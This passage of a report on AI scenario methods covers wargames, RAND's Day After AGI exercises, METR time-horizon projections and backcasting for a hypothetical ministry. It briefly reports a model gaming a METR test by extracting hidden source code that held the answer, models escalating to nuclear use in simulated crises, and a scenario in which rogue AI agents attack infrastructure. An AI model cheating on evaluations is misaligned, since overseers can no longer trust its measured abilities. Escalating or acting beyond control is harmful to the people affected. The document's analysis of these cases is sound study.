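| One objection accepted | 8 or more | 15 of 36 | 42% |
| Nothing accepted, or one of each | 7 or more | 21 of 36 | 58% |
| One argument accepted | 6 or more | 26 of 36 | 72% |
| Two arguments accepted | 5 or more | 30 of 36 | 83% |

The umpire accepts the argument and rejects the objection, because an old model needs few engineers. The roll is 6, and the point the umpire added is just enough for the action to succeed. The older model is now running, and every player must account for it. On the next turn, the chief executive might argue that other governments want the same favor and that the supplier can charge for it. The ministry would then have kept its service but lost control of its budget, an outcome its staff might not have thought to write down.

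A story that depends on four such actions succeeding in a row has a 12 percent chance with no adjustments and a 27 percent chance if the umpire adds 1 each time. An umpire who trusts American suppliers could more than double the chance of a reassuring ending without making any unreasonable rulings. The Cove, an Australian Army website, warns that inexperienced players bring their own biases into loosely structured games and recommends an umpire to control this, but that doesn't address the umpire's own biases.

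Designers can also use the rules to direct players' attention. *28 years later* (2016), one designer's recollections of early matrix games, describes a 1994 game about the Spanish Civil War in which each player had to submit two written arguments a turn, one political and one military. He ruled on them in the order they arrived, which drove the pace. The ministry could similarly require one argument about the supplier and one about politics at home, a subject that published AI scenarios tend to neglect.

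### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is the longest-running AI game with a published account. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran it 43 times between 2020 and 2024, and several patterns recurred. Players on all sides tried to accumulate researchers, computing power and data. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. American technology firms and American leaders often clashed over the use of AI in autonomous weapons, but made agreements over policy or resources.

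Some of these results may reflect the game as much as the players. If researchers, chips and data produce progress in a game, sensible players will collect them, whatever real governments might do. The designers and facilitators also had to decide how much a chip shortage would slow development, so that pattern partly reflects their beliefs. The dispute over weapons is more informative because it came from players with different goals. All the games predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, so they now mainly show how informed people expected an AI race to go.

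### Day After AGI

RAND's Day After exercises are seminar games with two turns. RAND used the format to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to information warfare. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes the information warfare exercise, which was set in a crisis between Iran and the United States. The current series, Day After AGI, places players 12 to 18 months in the future.

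In the Two Moonshots scenario, which Predd and colleagues ran six times, players advise the president of the United States. A simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the players consider courses of action that their staffs have prepared. In the first turn, intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that it considers AGI and asks for direct government support.

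Players often recommended investing in AI and relaxing energy regulations. They also looked for ways to give American laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed most about China. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hinder China's, while those who emphasized safety were willing to trade some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

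The exercises seem to have exposed these differences without resolving them. Their clearest practical lesson was the need for better information, because players had to judge technical claims about China's 12-month schedule and the company's announcement without being able to check either. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to build its own understanding of frontier AI at home and abroad, be able to assess quickly whether AGI gives a lasting advantage to whoever gets it first, and agree on a framework for working with developers.

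RAND has since published more games in the same format. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which rogue AI agents attack American infrastructure. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a game about a biological disaster, which had 119 participants. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials taking part in each country.

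| Game | Runs | Crisis | What players wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure leaves 26 people dead in Los Angeles. A week later, investigators trace it to AI agents that nobody controls. | Faster attribution; ways to shut down selected machines; a back channel to China |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. | Above all, better biological surveillance and early warning |
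| European exercises | 3 | Criminals exploit FlowGPT, a fictional model backed by the players' own government. Then an equally capable model appears that anyone can download. | Agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis; independent tests of AI models |

Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in the first year of the AGI series, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that averages about 13 players. *RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations.

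### What players add

Players have to act before they know what is happening, whereas someone reading the scenario as a story can read on to find out. In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, players had to recommend a response while they still considered China, terrorists and a rogue AI possible attackers, and the best responses were incompatible. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and prepared for trouble around Taiwan, but against a rogue AI they would have needed China's help to lock down networks.

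Delay can also be a finding, and Girven includes "moments of hesitation" in the evidence from the exercises. In Europe, officials debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis when they could have been responding. A scenario writer would probably have covered this in one sentence, with the government declaring an emergency on the second day. The officials were also reluctant to act against a developer that their own government had funded, because that meant admitting a failure. The ministry would be in the same position if it paid for a national data center and then found a fault in the systems running there.

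Players also raise issues that the designers may not have considered. In two of the four runs of Robot Insurgency, they debated whether the government should encourage civilians to destroy dangerous robots. Some thought the scale of the threat might justify it, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck machines needed for the recovery.

All four groups wanted to prepare a back channel to China in case of a rogue AI. More than a year later, the US government announced its channel for AI incidents, though that decision may have been unrelated to the exercises.

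### What the designer decides

In the RAND games, every player represents the same government, so nobody plays the Chinese leadership, the company that claims to have AGI, or the rogue agents. Players can surprise one another in argument, but no opponent can exploit their mistakes. Adding even one player as the supplier's chief executive, as in the ministry's game, would test whether a company would accept what the officials had agreed.

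The designer has also written the second turn before the first one begins. Whatever players recommend about China's program, the American company still asks for help. In the European exercises, the downloadable model removed whatever leverage officials had over the developer of FlowGPT. Fixing the turns in advance keeps the sessions short and comparable, but players can't avert the second crisis. Mouat, who commands the wargaming school at the UK Defence Academy, tells designers that players should "do, rather than be told". A matrix game fits that advice better, though play may stray from the question the ministry wanted to examine.

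The opening crisis is also an assumption. Players in Two Moonshots can doubt the company's claim, but they can't spend the session on slow progress or a shortage of engineers, because the designer chose a different problem. Because the horizon is near, players also assume that technology, politics and foreign relations are much as they are today, unless the scenario specifies otherwise. That is reasonable for a crisis a year away, but it makes the format a poor way to test plans for a data center that takes three years to build.

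Games also encourage action. Players who spend two hours on a crisis want to do something about it, and waiting for more evidence is dull. League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, point out in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that this bias "runs contrary to reality". A game in which every group takes drastic measures is therefore weak evidence that real governments would do the same.

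### Six games and a percentage

Suppose the players seek an agreement with China in two of six games. This does not establish a one-in-three chance that a real government would do the same. Six games provide very little information even about the players, because the result is compatible with both a 60 percent and a 10 percent rate among all such groups. If 60 percent would seek an agreement, two or fewer groups in a series of six would do so about 18 percent of the time. If only 10 percent would, two or more would do so about 11 percent of the time.

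The runs are seldom identical either. Smith and colleagues changed the scenario slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion, and the players varied even more. Current or former government officials made up 2 of the 14 players in the first run of Robot Insurgency, 3 of 13 in the second, 1 of 12 in the third and all 11 in the fourth. If the fourth group had behaved differently, nobody could have known whether the cause was the players' government experience, chance or the revised scenario.

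More games would reduce the effect of chance, and a thousand might show how often groups like these would seek an agreement in the crisis. But every game begins with the crisis already under way, so the results can't show how likely it is, which is the probability that matters most to a planner. The ministry's 15 percent chance of an American restriction has to come from forecasters.

### Language models as players

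A team can use language models to repeat a game hundreds of times in hours, but the models may not play as people would. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early study by Rivera and colleagues in which eight countries, each run by a model, chose from 27 preset actions during a 14-day crisis. Escalation occurred in every scenario, and no model reduced the tension over the course of a game. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts and changed their answers when the scenario changed.

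A more recent comparison, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), found more mixed results. It gave people and six models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the same geopolitical scenarios. Both the people and the models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The increase was largest for Mistral, smallest for Qwen and moderate for people. On political questions, most models, like people, preferred diplomacy and coordination. On economic questions, people, ChatGPT and Gemini favored working more closely with partners, while Claude, Mistral and Qwen put more emphasis on sanctions and supply chains. A team that used one model to stand in for people would therefore get a different economic policy depending on which model it picked.

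In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models led opposing nuclear states. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, according to League and Dawson. The rules had a large effect on how far GPT-5.2 escalated. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, its median peak was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. It reached 1,000 twice, both times because of a rule for accidents. Claude's median peak was about 850 with or without a deadline. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) identifies two of the models as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Developers have since released newer models, which may play differently.

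Other tests have found restraint. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models chose to escalate only once in more than 700 valid decisions about trade, border disputes and similar problems. League and Dawson expected escalation when they set two nuclear-armed states against each other over a border, but the models found ways to avoid it, even after League and Dawson gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when that side received an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

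League and Dawson suspect that a game's objectives, more than a model's character, cause the escalation, but they acknowledge that they ran each version only a few times. Unlike Payne's players, theirs set their own goals at first and could propose any move instead of choosing from a menu. Either difference could explain the results.

Repeating a game doesn't remove a bias that the model brings to every run. League and Dawson compare the bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which makes a hundred weighings consistent but wrong. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier, apparently because the model was reproducing history. A model asked to play Beijing in an AI race could just as easily reproduce the Cold War.

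Models are still worth studying as players because officials may soon take advice from them in real crises. The ministry could make more modest use of a model by having it play the supplier in a rehearsal, to find gaps in the rules before taking up officials' time. It shouldn't present the model's choices as evidence of what a supplier would do.

### Repeated runs and written rulings

Designers can reply that critics expect the wrong thing from games. Girven describes RAND's aim as "not prediction but preparedness". By that standard, repeating a game with new players is useful because it separates one person's preoccupation from a problem that keeps coming up. In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, players wanted to know who was behind the attack and doubted that the government could shut down the right machines. Four groups are too few to support a percentage, but they are enough to justify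 finding out whether the government could do so. RAND also designed the format to be repeated, with two-hour sessions that require no preparation from players.

Smith and colleagues plan a stronger test, in which players face the same crisis with a new capability, such as fast attribution of cyberattacks. The ministry could do something similar by running its game six times and giving three randomly chosen groups a contract that guarantees access to older models. Suppose three of the six groups panic and try to buy their own machines at any price, and all three lack the guarantee. There are 20 ways to choose three groups out of six, so if the guarantee made no difference, the chance of that split would be one in 20. That is decent evidence for a small experiment, as long as nobody changes the script between runs. RAND tends to improve its scenarios between runs, which leads to better discussions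 but makes the results harder to compare.

League and Dawson propose running one scenario a few hundred times on a single fixed version of a model, varying only the goals and whether the model moves freely or chooses from a menu. They would then test whether the findings hold for other models, and compare the models' play with people's and with mathematically optimal strategies. They have an interest in the proposal because their own laboratory would be a natural place to do this work, but the experiment is cheap and would settle a question that their games couldn't.

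Written rulings help readers check how the umpire's beliefs affected the game. In RAND's seminar games, notetakers record the discussion, and analysts who watched it review the notes. A matrix game can leave a more exact record, with each argument, objection, adjustment and roll on its own line. A reader who disputes a ruling can then see how much depended on it. In the ministry's game, a reader who thinks the supplier would have needed all its engineers can accept the American official's objection and cancel the extra point. The roll of 6 then fails, the older model stays off, and the rest of the game has to be replayed.

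## Working back from an end state and projecting forward from trends

Planners who use backcasting choose the ending first and work backward, unlike players in a wargame, who can't know where they will finish. CIO Wiki's *Backcasting* traces the term to John Robinson in 1982. In *Futures under glass: a recipe for people who hate to predict*, Robinson (1990) proposed the method for changes 20 to 100 years ahead and applied it to national environment and development problems. Over such long periods a government's own decisions strongly affect the result, so a forecast would partly be a guess about what the government will do. Saglietti (2026), citing Robinson, argues that futures are a matter of choice as well as likelihood.

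Planners can also project a trend forward from the present, or stipulate an end state, which means assuming it has arrived and exploring its effects. Given the statement "AGI exists in 2032", a team that projects forward checks whether current trends would lead to AGI by then. A team that backcasts works out what must have happened between 2027 and 2032. A team that stipulates starts in 2032 and considers what governments would do next.

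### Assuming that AGI exists

*Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), which Jacob Stokes wrote for the Washington think tank CNAS, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, then examines how it could change the competition between the United States and China. Stokes makes no judgment about whether or when AGI will emerge.

Stokes proposes five mechanisms: AGI could raise economic growth and output, strengthen one state's influence over the world's information, provide new military capabilities, escape control on a large scale, or have political effects that follow from the other four. He doesn't expect AGI to bring dominance automatically, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and AGI would have to do valuable tasks at a reasonable cost compared with the alternatives.

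He then works through four phases of possession. The second column below is invented, and applies each phase to the ministry.

| Phase | What the ministry might face |
|---|---|
| Both states are pursuing AGI | American suppliers want foreign customers and sell to allies |
| One state is on the cusp of AGI | If it is the United States, Washington fears theft and keeps the newest systems at home |
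| One state has AGI and the other does not | An American lead makes access a reward for loyal allies; a Chinese lead diverts American computing capacity into catching up |
| Both states have AGI | Suppliers compete for allied customers again, or the two governments agree to restrict exports |

The ministry's team could fill in this table in an afternoon, even if its members disagree by 20 years about when AGI will arrive. But the table doesn't show how long each phase lasts. Washington may not have time to restrict anything if the second phase lasts three weeks, while three years could be enough for the ministry to build a data center. Stokes acknowledges that the phases may blur together if AGI doesn't arrive as a distinct event that others can observe. RAND also fixed results in advance with its outcome axis, but its writers had to explain how each one came about.

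The first phase is also less certain than it looks. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the central goal it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. If China concentrates on cheaper, less capable systems, the two states might never enter the sequence together. His recommendation that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first applies only if China pursues it.

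### Projecting METR's time horizon

Probably the best-known trend in AI is METR's time horizon. The 50 percent horizon is the length of task that an AI agent should complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates it. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on most of them. It runs an AI agent six times on each task, then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50 percent. An agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for 16 hours.

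*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the pace may have quickened to one doubling every four months in 2024. The dates below extend these rates from a 16-hour horizon in May 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, so reaching it would take 3.4 doublings.

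| Target | Doublings needed | One every four months | One every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months (July 2027) | 24 months (May 2028) |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months (September 2028) | 49 months (June 2030) |

In the ministry's matrix, fast progress means that AI systems can complete year-long projects without supervision before the end of 2029. The horizon reaches a working year by then at the quicker rate, but not until 2030 at the slower rate, which fits neither end of the axis. Even the quicker date is too early for unsupervised work, because a system that fails half the time still needs supervision.

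The starting point is also uncertain. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few suitable tasks, so the whole projection lies beyond the range that METR could measure well. A month later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

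On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newer measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse where the work required judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

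Evidence from real work supports similar conclusions about the level of ability and, less clearly, about its growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the tasks of the company's own researchers.

| Human time the task would take | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents still failed at more than half of the shorter tasks in October, so the 50 percent horizon for this work is probably two or three hours, far below 16 hours. But they did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could handle at that range of success rates more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's slower trend.

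In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam applies a stricter standard of 80 percent success and puts the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the company's figures upward, and nine minutes at Google. He also argues that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict. This is compatible with the table, because agents can succeed more often at long tasks without becoming reliable at short ones. Naam's standard matters more to a ministry that wants to leave a system unsupervised.

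### A causal story and its grades

A straight projection assumes that whatever caused past growth will continue at the same rate. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) draws on trends, wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI, but also includes a reason for the rate to change. In its story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain focuses on AI that is good at AI research. Each model helps the company build the next one sooner, and AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027.

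The causal story lets readers check whether AI is speeding up AI research, as well as whether the dates are right. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, discusses the tradeoff of including so much detail in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed story provides specific hypotheses, even if any particular one is unlikely.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its own scenario, AI 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on quantifiable measures ran at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace.

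| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over the others | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The scenario was published in April 2025, 21 months before the start of 2027. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the progress it describes for those months would take 32 months, so the leap to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The AI Futures Project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the leap to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

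Few scenario writers grade themselves this openly, but the 65 percent figure depends on how the predictions are combined. It is an average across categories of prediction, while the average of the individual predictions is 75 percent and their median is 84 percent. Progress on coding time horizons was slightly ahead of schedule compared with a typical run of the writers' original model, but a third behind compared with the graph they published, which contained an error.

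By November the writers had changed their minds about the pace. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI development was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that, if that is right, the speedup from AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now think that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down.

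The first grade averages many indicators, while the second covers only AI's effect on research, the scenario's central causal link. Good evidence on that link would matter more than a dozen revenue figures, but Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report, so outsiders can't check it. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, takes the possibility seriously but puts it below 50 percent for 2027.

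### Cut off in 2032

The ministry can also work backward from an outcome it fears. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) advises teams to explore a range of futures in a separate exercise before they backcast, because otherwise the future they choose may simply extend the present. The ministry has done that with its matrix, and chooses to examine being cut off from foreign frontier AI in 2032.

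The team starts with a precise ending in which, on July 1, 2032, the ministry can't use any foreign AI model less than two years old. This requires that its American suppliers have stopped serving it, no other foreign supplier has replaced them, and the ministry can't run a recent foreign model itself. Preventing any one of these conditions would prevent the cutoff. If the team had started from an ending it wanted, it would have had to bring about every condition for that ending.

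The team estimates how long it would take to prevent each required condition, then counts back from July 2032. The times for approving a model and building a data center come from earlier exercises, and the others are new assumptions.

| Condition for the cutoff | What would prevent it | Time needed | Last date to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| American suppliers have stopped | An agreement with Washington that guarantees access | 24 months | July 2030 |
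| Nobody has replaced them | Approval of a supplier in a third country for secret work | 14 months | May 2031 |
| The ministry can't run a recent model itself | A data center, together with the right to keep copies of models | 12 months for the budget and 36 to build; six months of talks before the contract renewal in December 2029 | July 2028 for the budget; June 2029 for the talks |

The last row shows that protection requires both a data center and the right to keep a model to run on it, which the ministry's choice between building and relying on suppliers had obscured. The minister therefore has two decision points for that row, 11 months apart, and missing either one makes acting on the other useless.

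The copies would also age. After the ministry's 14-month approval process, a model has ten months left before it is two years old, so the data center would postpone the cutoff by ten months at most. Cutting approval to four months would double that to 20 months, probably for much less money than a larger building would cost.

### What each approach misses

A trend line gives little indication of when the trend will end. METR has seen no sign of slowing, so it doesn't fit a curve that levels off, but it also explains that the early part of such a curve looks exponential. Small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. In early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies devoted a sizable part of their computing power to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The historical data alone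 couldn't have shown whether that prediction was right.

Trend projections also leave out the reactions that trends provoke. Lifland and his colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown, despite the recent training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. That assumption is reasonable for a forecast meant to persuade people to slow down, but a defense ministry needs to know what happens if they do. It can project a six-month pause as a separate case.

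Even if a trend holds, a projection depends on what level the analyst thinks AI must reach. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought AI would need to replace software engineers from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the projected date forward by about six months. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough, and added methods based on programmers' productivity and company revenue.

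Backcasting has nearly the opposite weakness, since a neat chain of steps can make the ending seem reachable or inevitable. MOVA's *Backcasting* (2025), a set of teaching slides, asks students to explain why the path to their imagined future is feasible, which leaves them little room to find that it isn't. When the ending is one that analysts fear, the danger is fatalism or an inflated budget. The ministry's forecasters put the chance of an American restriction at 15 percent. Suppose a restriction would leave the ministry without a replacement supplier half the time, and in half of those cases it would also have no recent model of its own. The chance of a complete cutoff by this route would then be 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.5, or just under 4 percent. The table of deadlines doesn't show how likely the cutoff is.

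The deadlines are also only as reliable as the date the team picked for the cutoff. If the cutoff came in July 2031, the budget request would be due in July 2027.

### Choosing for a defense decision

Projection is most useful for quantities with a long record and decisions that officials can revise, such as how much computing time to buy next year. A team can update a projection in minutes, whereas official trend reports come out every few years. Backcasting suits decisions with long lead times, especially when the end state would be bad enough to prepare for even if it is unlikely. Stipulation is better for powers and agreements that must exist before a crisis, regardless of when it comes. The ministry could use Stokes's second phase to draft the guarantee it wants from Washington, without first deciding when anyone will be on the cusp of AGI.

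Combining projection with backcasting helps the ministry make its budget decision. Both projected dates for a working-month horizon fall before July 2028, the last date to request money for the data center. The minister can reserve a site in 2027, wait to see whether the projections held, and still meet the deadline, provided METR's longer tasks allow a reliable measurement by then. If the team thinks a cutoff in 2031 is nearly as plausible as one in 2032, waiting is too risky.

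## Judging the quality and influence of a scenario set

The invented ministry now has a matrix, a table of 243 combinations, the record of a wargame and a list of deadlines. The minister may reasonably ask whether the work is good and whether it will affect her decisions. These questions need separate evidence, because a ministry might ignore careful scenarios or change its budget in response to careless ones.

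Four tests of quality are useful, and a set can pass one and fail another. The table applies them to the ministry's original matrix.

| Test | What to ask | The ministry's matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | Could the events in each story happen together, given what each actor wants? | Mostly passes. Catching Up is doubtful if only American firms can afford fast progress. |
| Range | Would a surprise resemble at least one of the futures? | Fails. No story covers a supplier that pauses its own service or AI agents that escape control. |
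| Usefulness for a decision | Do the options do better in some futures than in others? | Partly passes. For the option of relying on suppliers, the second axis adds almost nothing. |
| Later accuracy | Did something like one of the futures happen? | Nobody can say until 2032. |

The ministry's staff can check whether scenarios are consistent and useful before the minister reads them. The Government Office for Science wanted its AI scenarios for 2030 to be coherent, to contrast with one another, and to help officials test policies, so it left out any action by the British government.

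### When a set fails

At most one of the ministry's four futures can happen, so at least three will not, even if the team has done excellent work. Spaniol and Rowland (2018) argue in *Defining scenario* that scenarios exist in sets, whose members are meaningful alternatives to one another. It therefore makes sense to judge the set as a whole. The set fails if none of its scenarios resembles what happened.

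The exception is a story that its writers present as a forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes *AI 2027* as a "descriptive forecast", so it was fair for the project to grade the accuracy of the story's dates.

People can disagree about whether the future turned out like a given scenario. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to include elements of each of its five scenarios. That is realistic, but it makes the set very hard to prove wrong, because a reader in 2030 will probably recognize something in all of them. A team can reduce this problem by listing, when it publishes, a few developments that would show the set had missed something important. A defense ministry, for example, might list a third country taking the lead in frontier AI.

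A set can also pass the range test too easily. A 2020 RAND report on Chinese grand strategy ends with four futures, called Triumphant, Ascendant, Stagnant and Imploding China. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock ask how futures that "encompass rise, fall, and everything in between" can help anyone form a strategy. The China of 2050 will almost certainly resemble one of the four, so a pass would mean little. Widening a set's range often makes it less useful for a decision.

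Reviews of past work mostly find that it underestimated the speed of change, as the early Global Trends reports did. A team that borrows trends from those reports will probably write scenarios that all unfold too slowly. The five scenarios in the 2021 edition run to 2040, so it is too early to judge their accuracy, but the National Intelligence Council's summaries of them don't mention AI, which already casts doubt on their range.

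In 1983, the director of central intelligence had a panel study intelligence judgments that came before large historical surprises. *The Limits of Prediction* (Bobby W., 2019), an article in a CIA journal, reports that the panel traced the most serious errors to forecasts of a single outcome and a "prejudice toward continuity". This finding supports writing several scenarios, but the panel chose only cases that had ended in surprise, so it did not count the times when analysts expected continuity and were right. Bobby W. thinks they often are.

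### The pull of detail

Suppose the staff write a story in which the ministry has its own AI system by July 2032. Parliament approves the money, the site gets its electricity connection, the chips arrive, the supplier lets the ministry keep a copy of its model, and the security staff approve that model in time. Each step has an 80 percent chance if the previous ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is:

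0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33, or 33 percent

A sixth step with the same probability would reduce the whole story's probability to 26 percent. For the five-step story to have an even chance, each step would need a probability of about 87 percent.

Adding steps to a scenario can't make it more probable, but readers tend to feel that it does, because each added step helps explain the next. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. Scoblic and Tetlock give the example of someone who thinks a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause, though the second includes the first.

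The 33 percent applies only to this path. The ministry might also lease an existing data center, so its chance of having a system by 2032 is higher. Bobby W. recommends describing the conditions that could produce an event instead of a single sequence of steps, because several paths often lead to the same event. But officials find their decision points in the steps, as Kahn insisted. The staff could keep the steps and list beside each one the alternatives that might serve the same purpose.

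Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, warn that when governments use fictional scenarios to predict the effects of AI and other new technologies, readers soon treat the imagined events as likely. A government that commissions stories about one threat makes that threat seem more probable, and a frightening story can lead officials to ignore probability altogether. Montgomery and Nelson do not object to imagining unlikely events, which can draw attention to dangers that officials would otherwise treat as impossible.

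Nancy Kanwisher found that 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was highly unlikely. Planning for it encouraged the country to keep its weapons ready to launch at short notice, which made an accidental launch more likely. The set was poor partly because its scenarios were so similar, and it may have done harm because people acted on it.

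Montgomery and Nelson advise writers to change only as much about the future as the story needs. They recommend avoiding heroic assumptions about technology, keeping to what real organizations can do, and including ordinary dangers along with exotic ones. The advice about organizations still holds, because armed forces still adopt AI slowly. The advice about technology is riskier for a long-range scenario set. In 2020, Montgomery and Nelson advised against assuming machine learning methods that did not yet exist. A writer who followed that rule would have had trouble describing the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

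### What scenarios do to judgment

Early experiments give mixed evidence on whether scenarios cure overconfidence, as advocates often claim. In Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), MBA students estimated quantities such as a profit margin or a market share. They widened their ranges after using scenarios, which suggests lower confidence, but there was no control group. For *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996), Kuhn and Sniezek gave 186 people one scenario, two or none, and asked them to forecast a quantity over the next 50 years. Reading scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts, whether they read one or two.

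A third experiment, by Meissner and Wulf in 2013, also used students. Scenario work reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded another way. The students also rated their own decisions as better, which is weaker evidence because people who have put effort into a method tend to believe it helped.

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, tested experts on real decisions. In workshops at American transportation agencies, executives, planners and others judged investments such as highways, rail lines and ports over a 30-year horizon. Each expert made recommendations before seeing any scenario. The researchers then randomly assigned the experts to one of three or four scenarios, keeping a similar mix of professions in each group. The groups worked on their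 own scenarios in the morning and compared results in the afternoon, then answered the same questions again.

| | State transportation department | Ocean port |
|---|---|---|
| Investments judged | 16 | 15 |
| Pairs of judgments, before and after | 343 | 285 |
| Pairs in which the advice or the confidence changed | 189 (55%) | 198 (69%) |
| Overall confidence | No significant change | 0.811 before, 0.814 after |

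Most judgments changed, but the gains and losses in confidence roughly canceled out. The advice became more cautious at the transportation department, where recommendations against an investment rose from 69 to 94 of the 343. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the scenarios and how much from a day of talking with colleagues.

These studies also measured different kinds of confidence. Schoemaker's students became less sure about a numerical estimate, while the transportation experts rated their confidence in a recommendation. The minister could easily become less certain about chip prices in 2032 and more certain that a small data center is the right choice.

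After working with only one scenario, experts became more favorable to an investment that was useful in that scenario and less favorable to one that was not. This result is more convincing because the experts were assigned their scenarios at random. However, the same experts also judged which investments were useful in each scenario, so the two measures are not independent. Even so, a staff that shows the minister only Priority Customers, the story in which Washington keeps the newest models for itself, is likely to make her keener on building.

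After seeing several scenarios, the experts preferred more flexible ways to make some investments. The ministry's equivalent is the small facility with room to expand. But flexibility costs money, and Phadnis and colleagues did not try to measure whether the flexible choices turned out better, because too many other things affect the result of a 30-year investment. They also discuss a study in which companies that used scenarios grew faster and earned more, but successful companies may simply be more likely to use scenarios.

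Together, the experiments are decent evidence that scenarios change people's advice, but they don't show that the advice improves. In Tetlock's experiments, mentioned earlier, developing scenarios made predictions worse.

### Scoring a signpost

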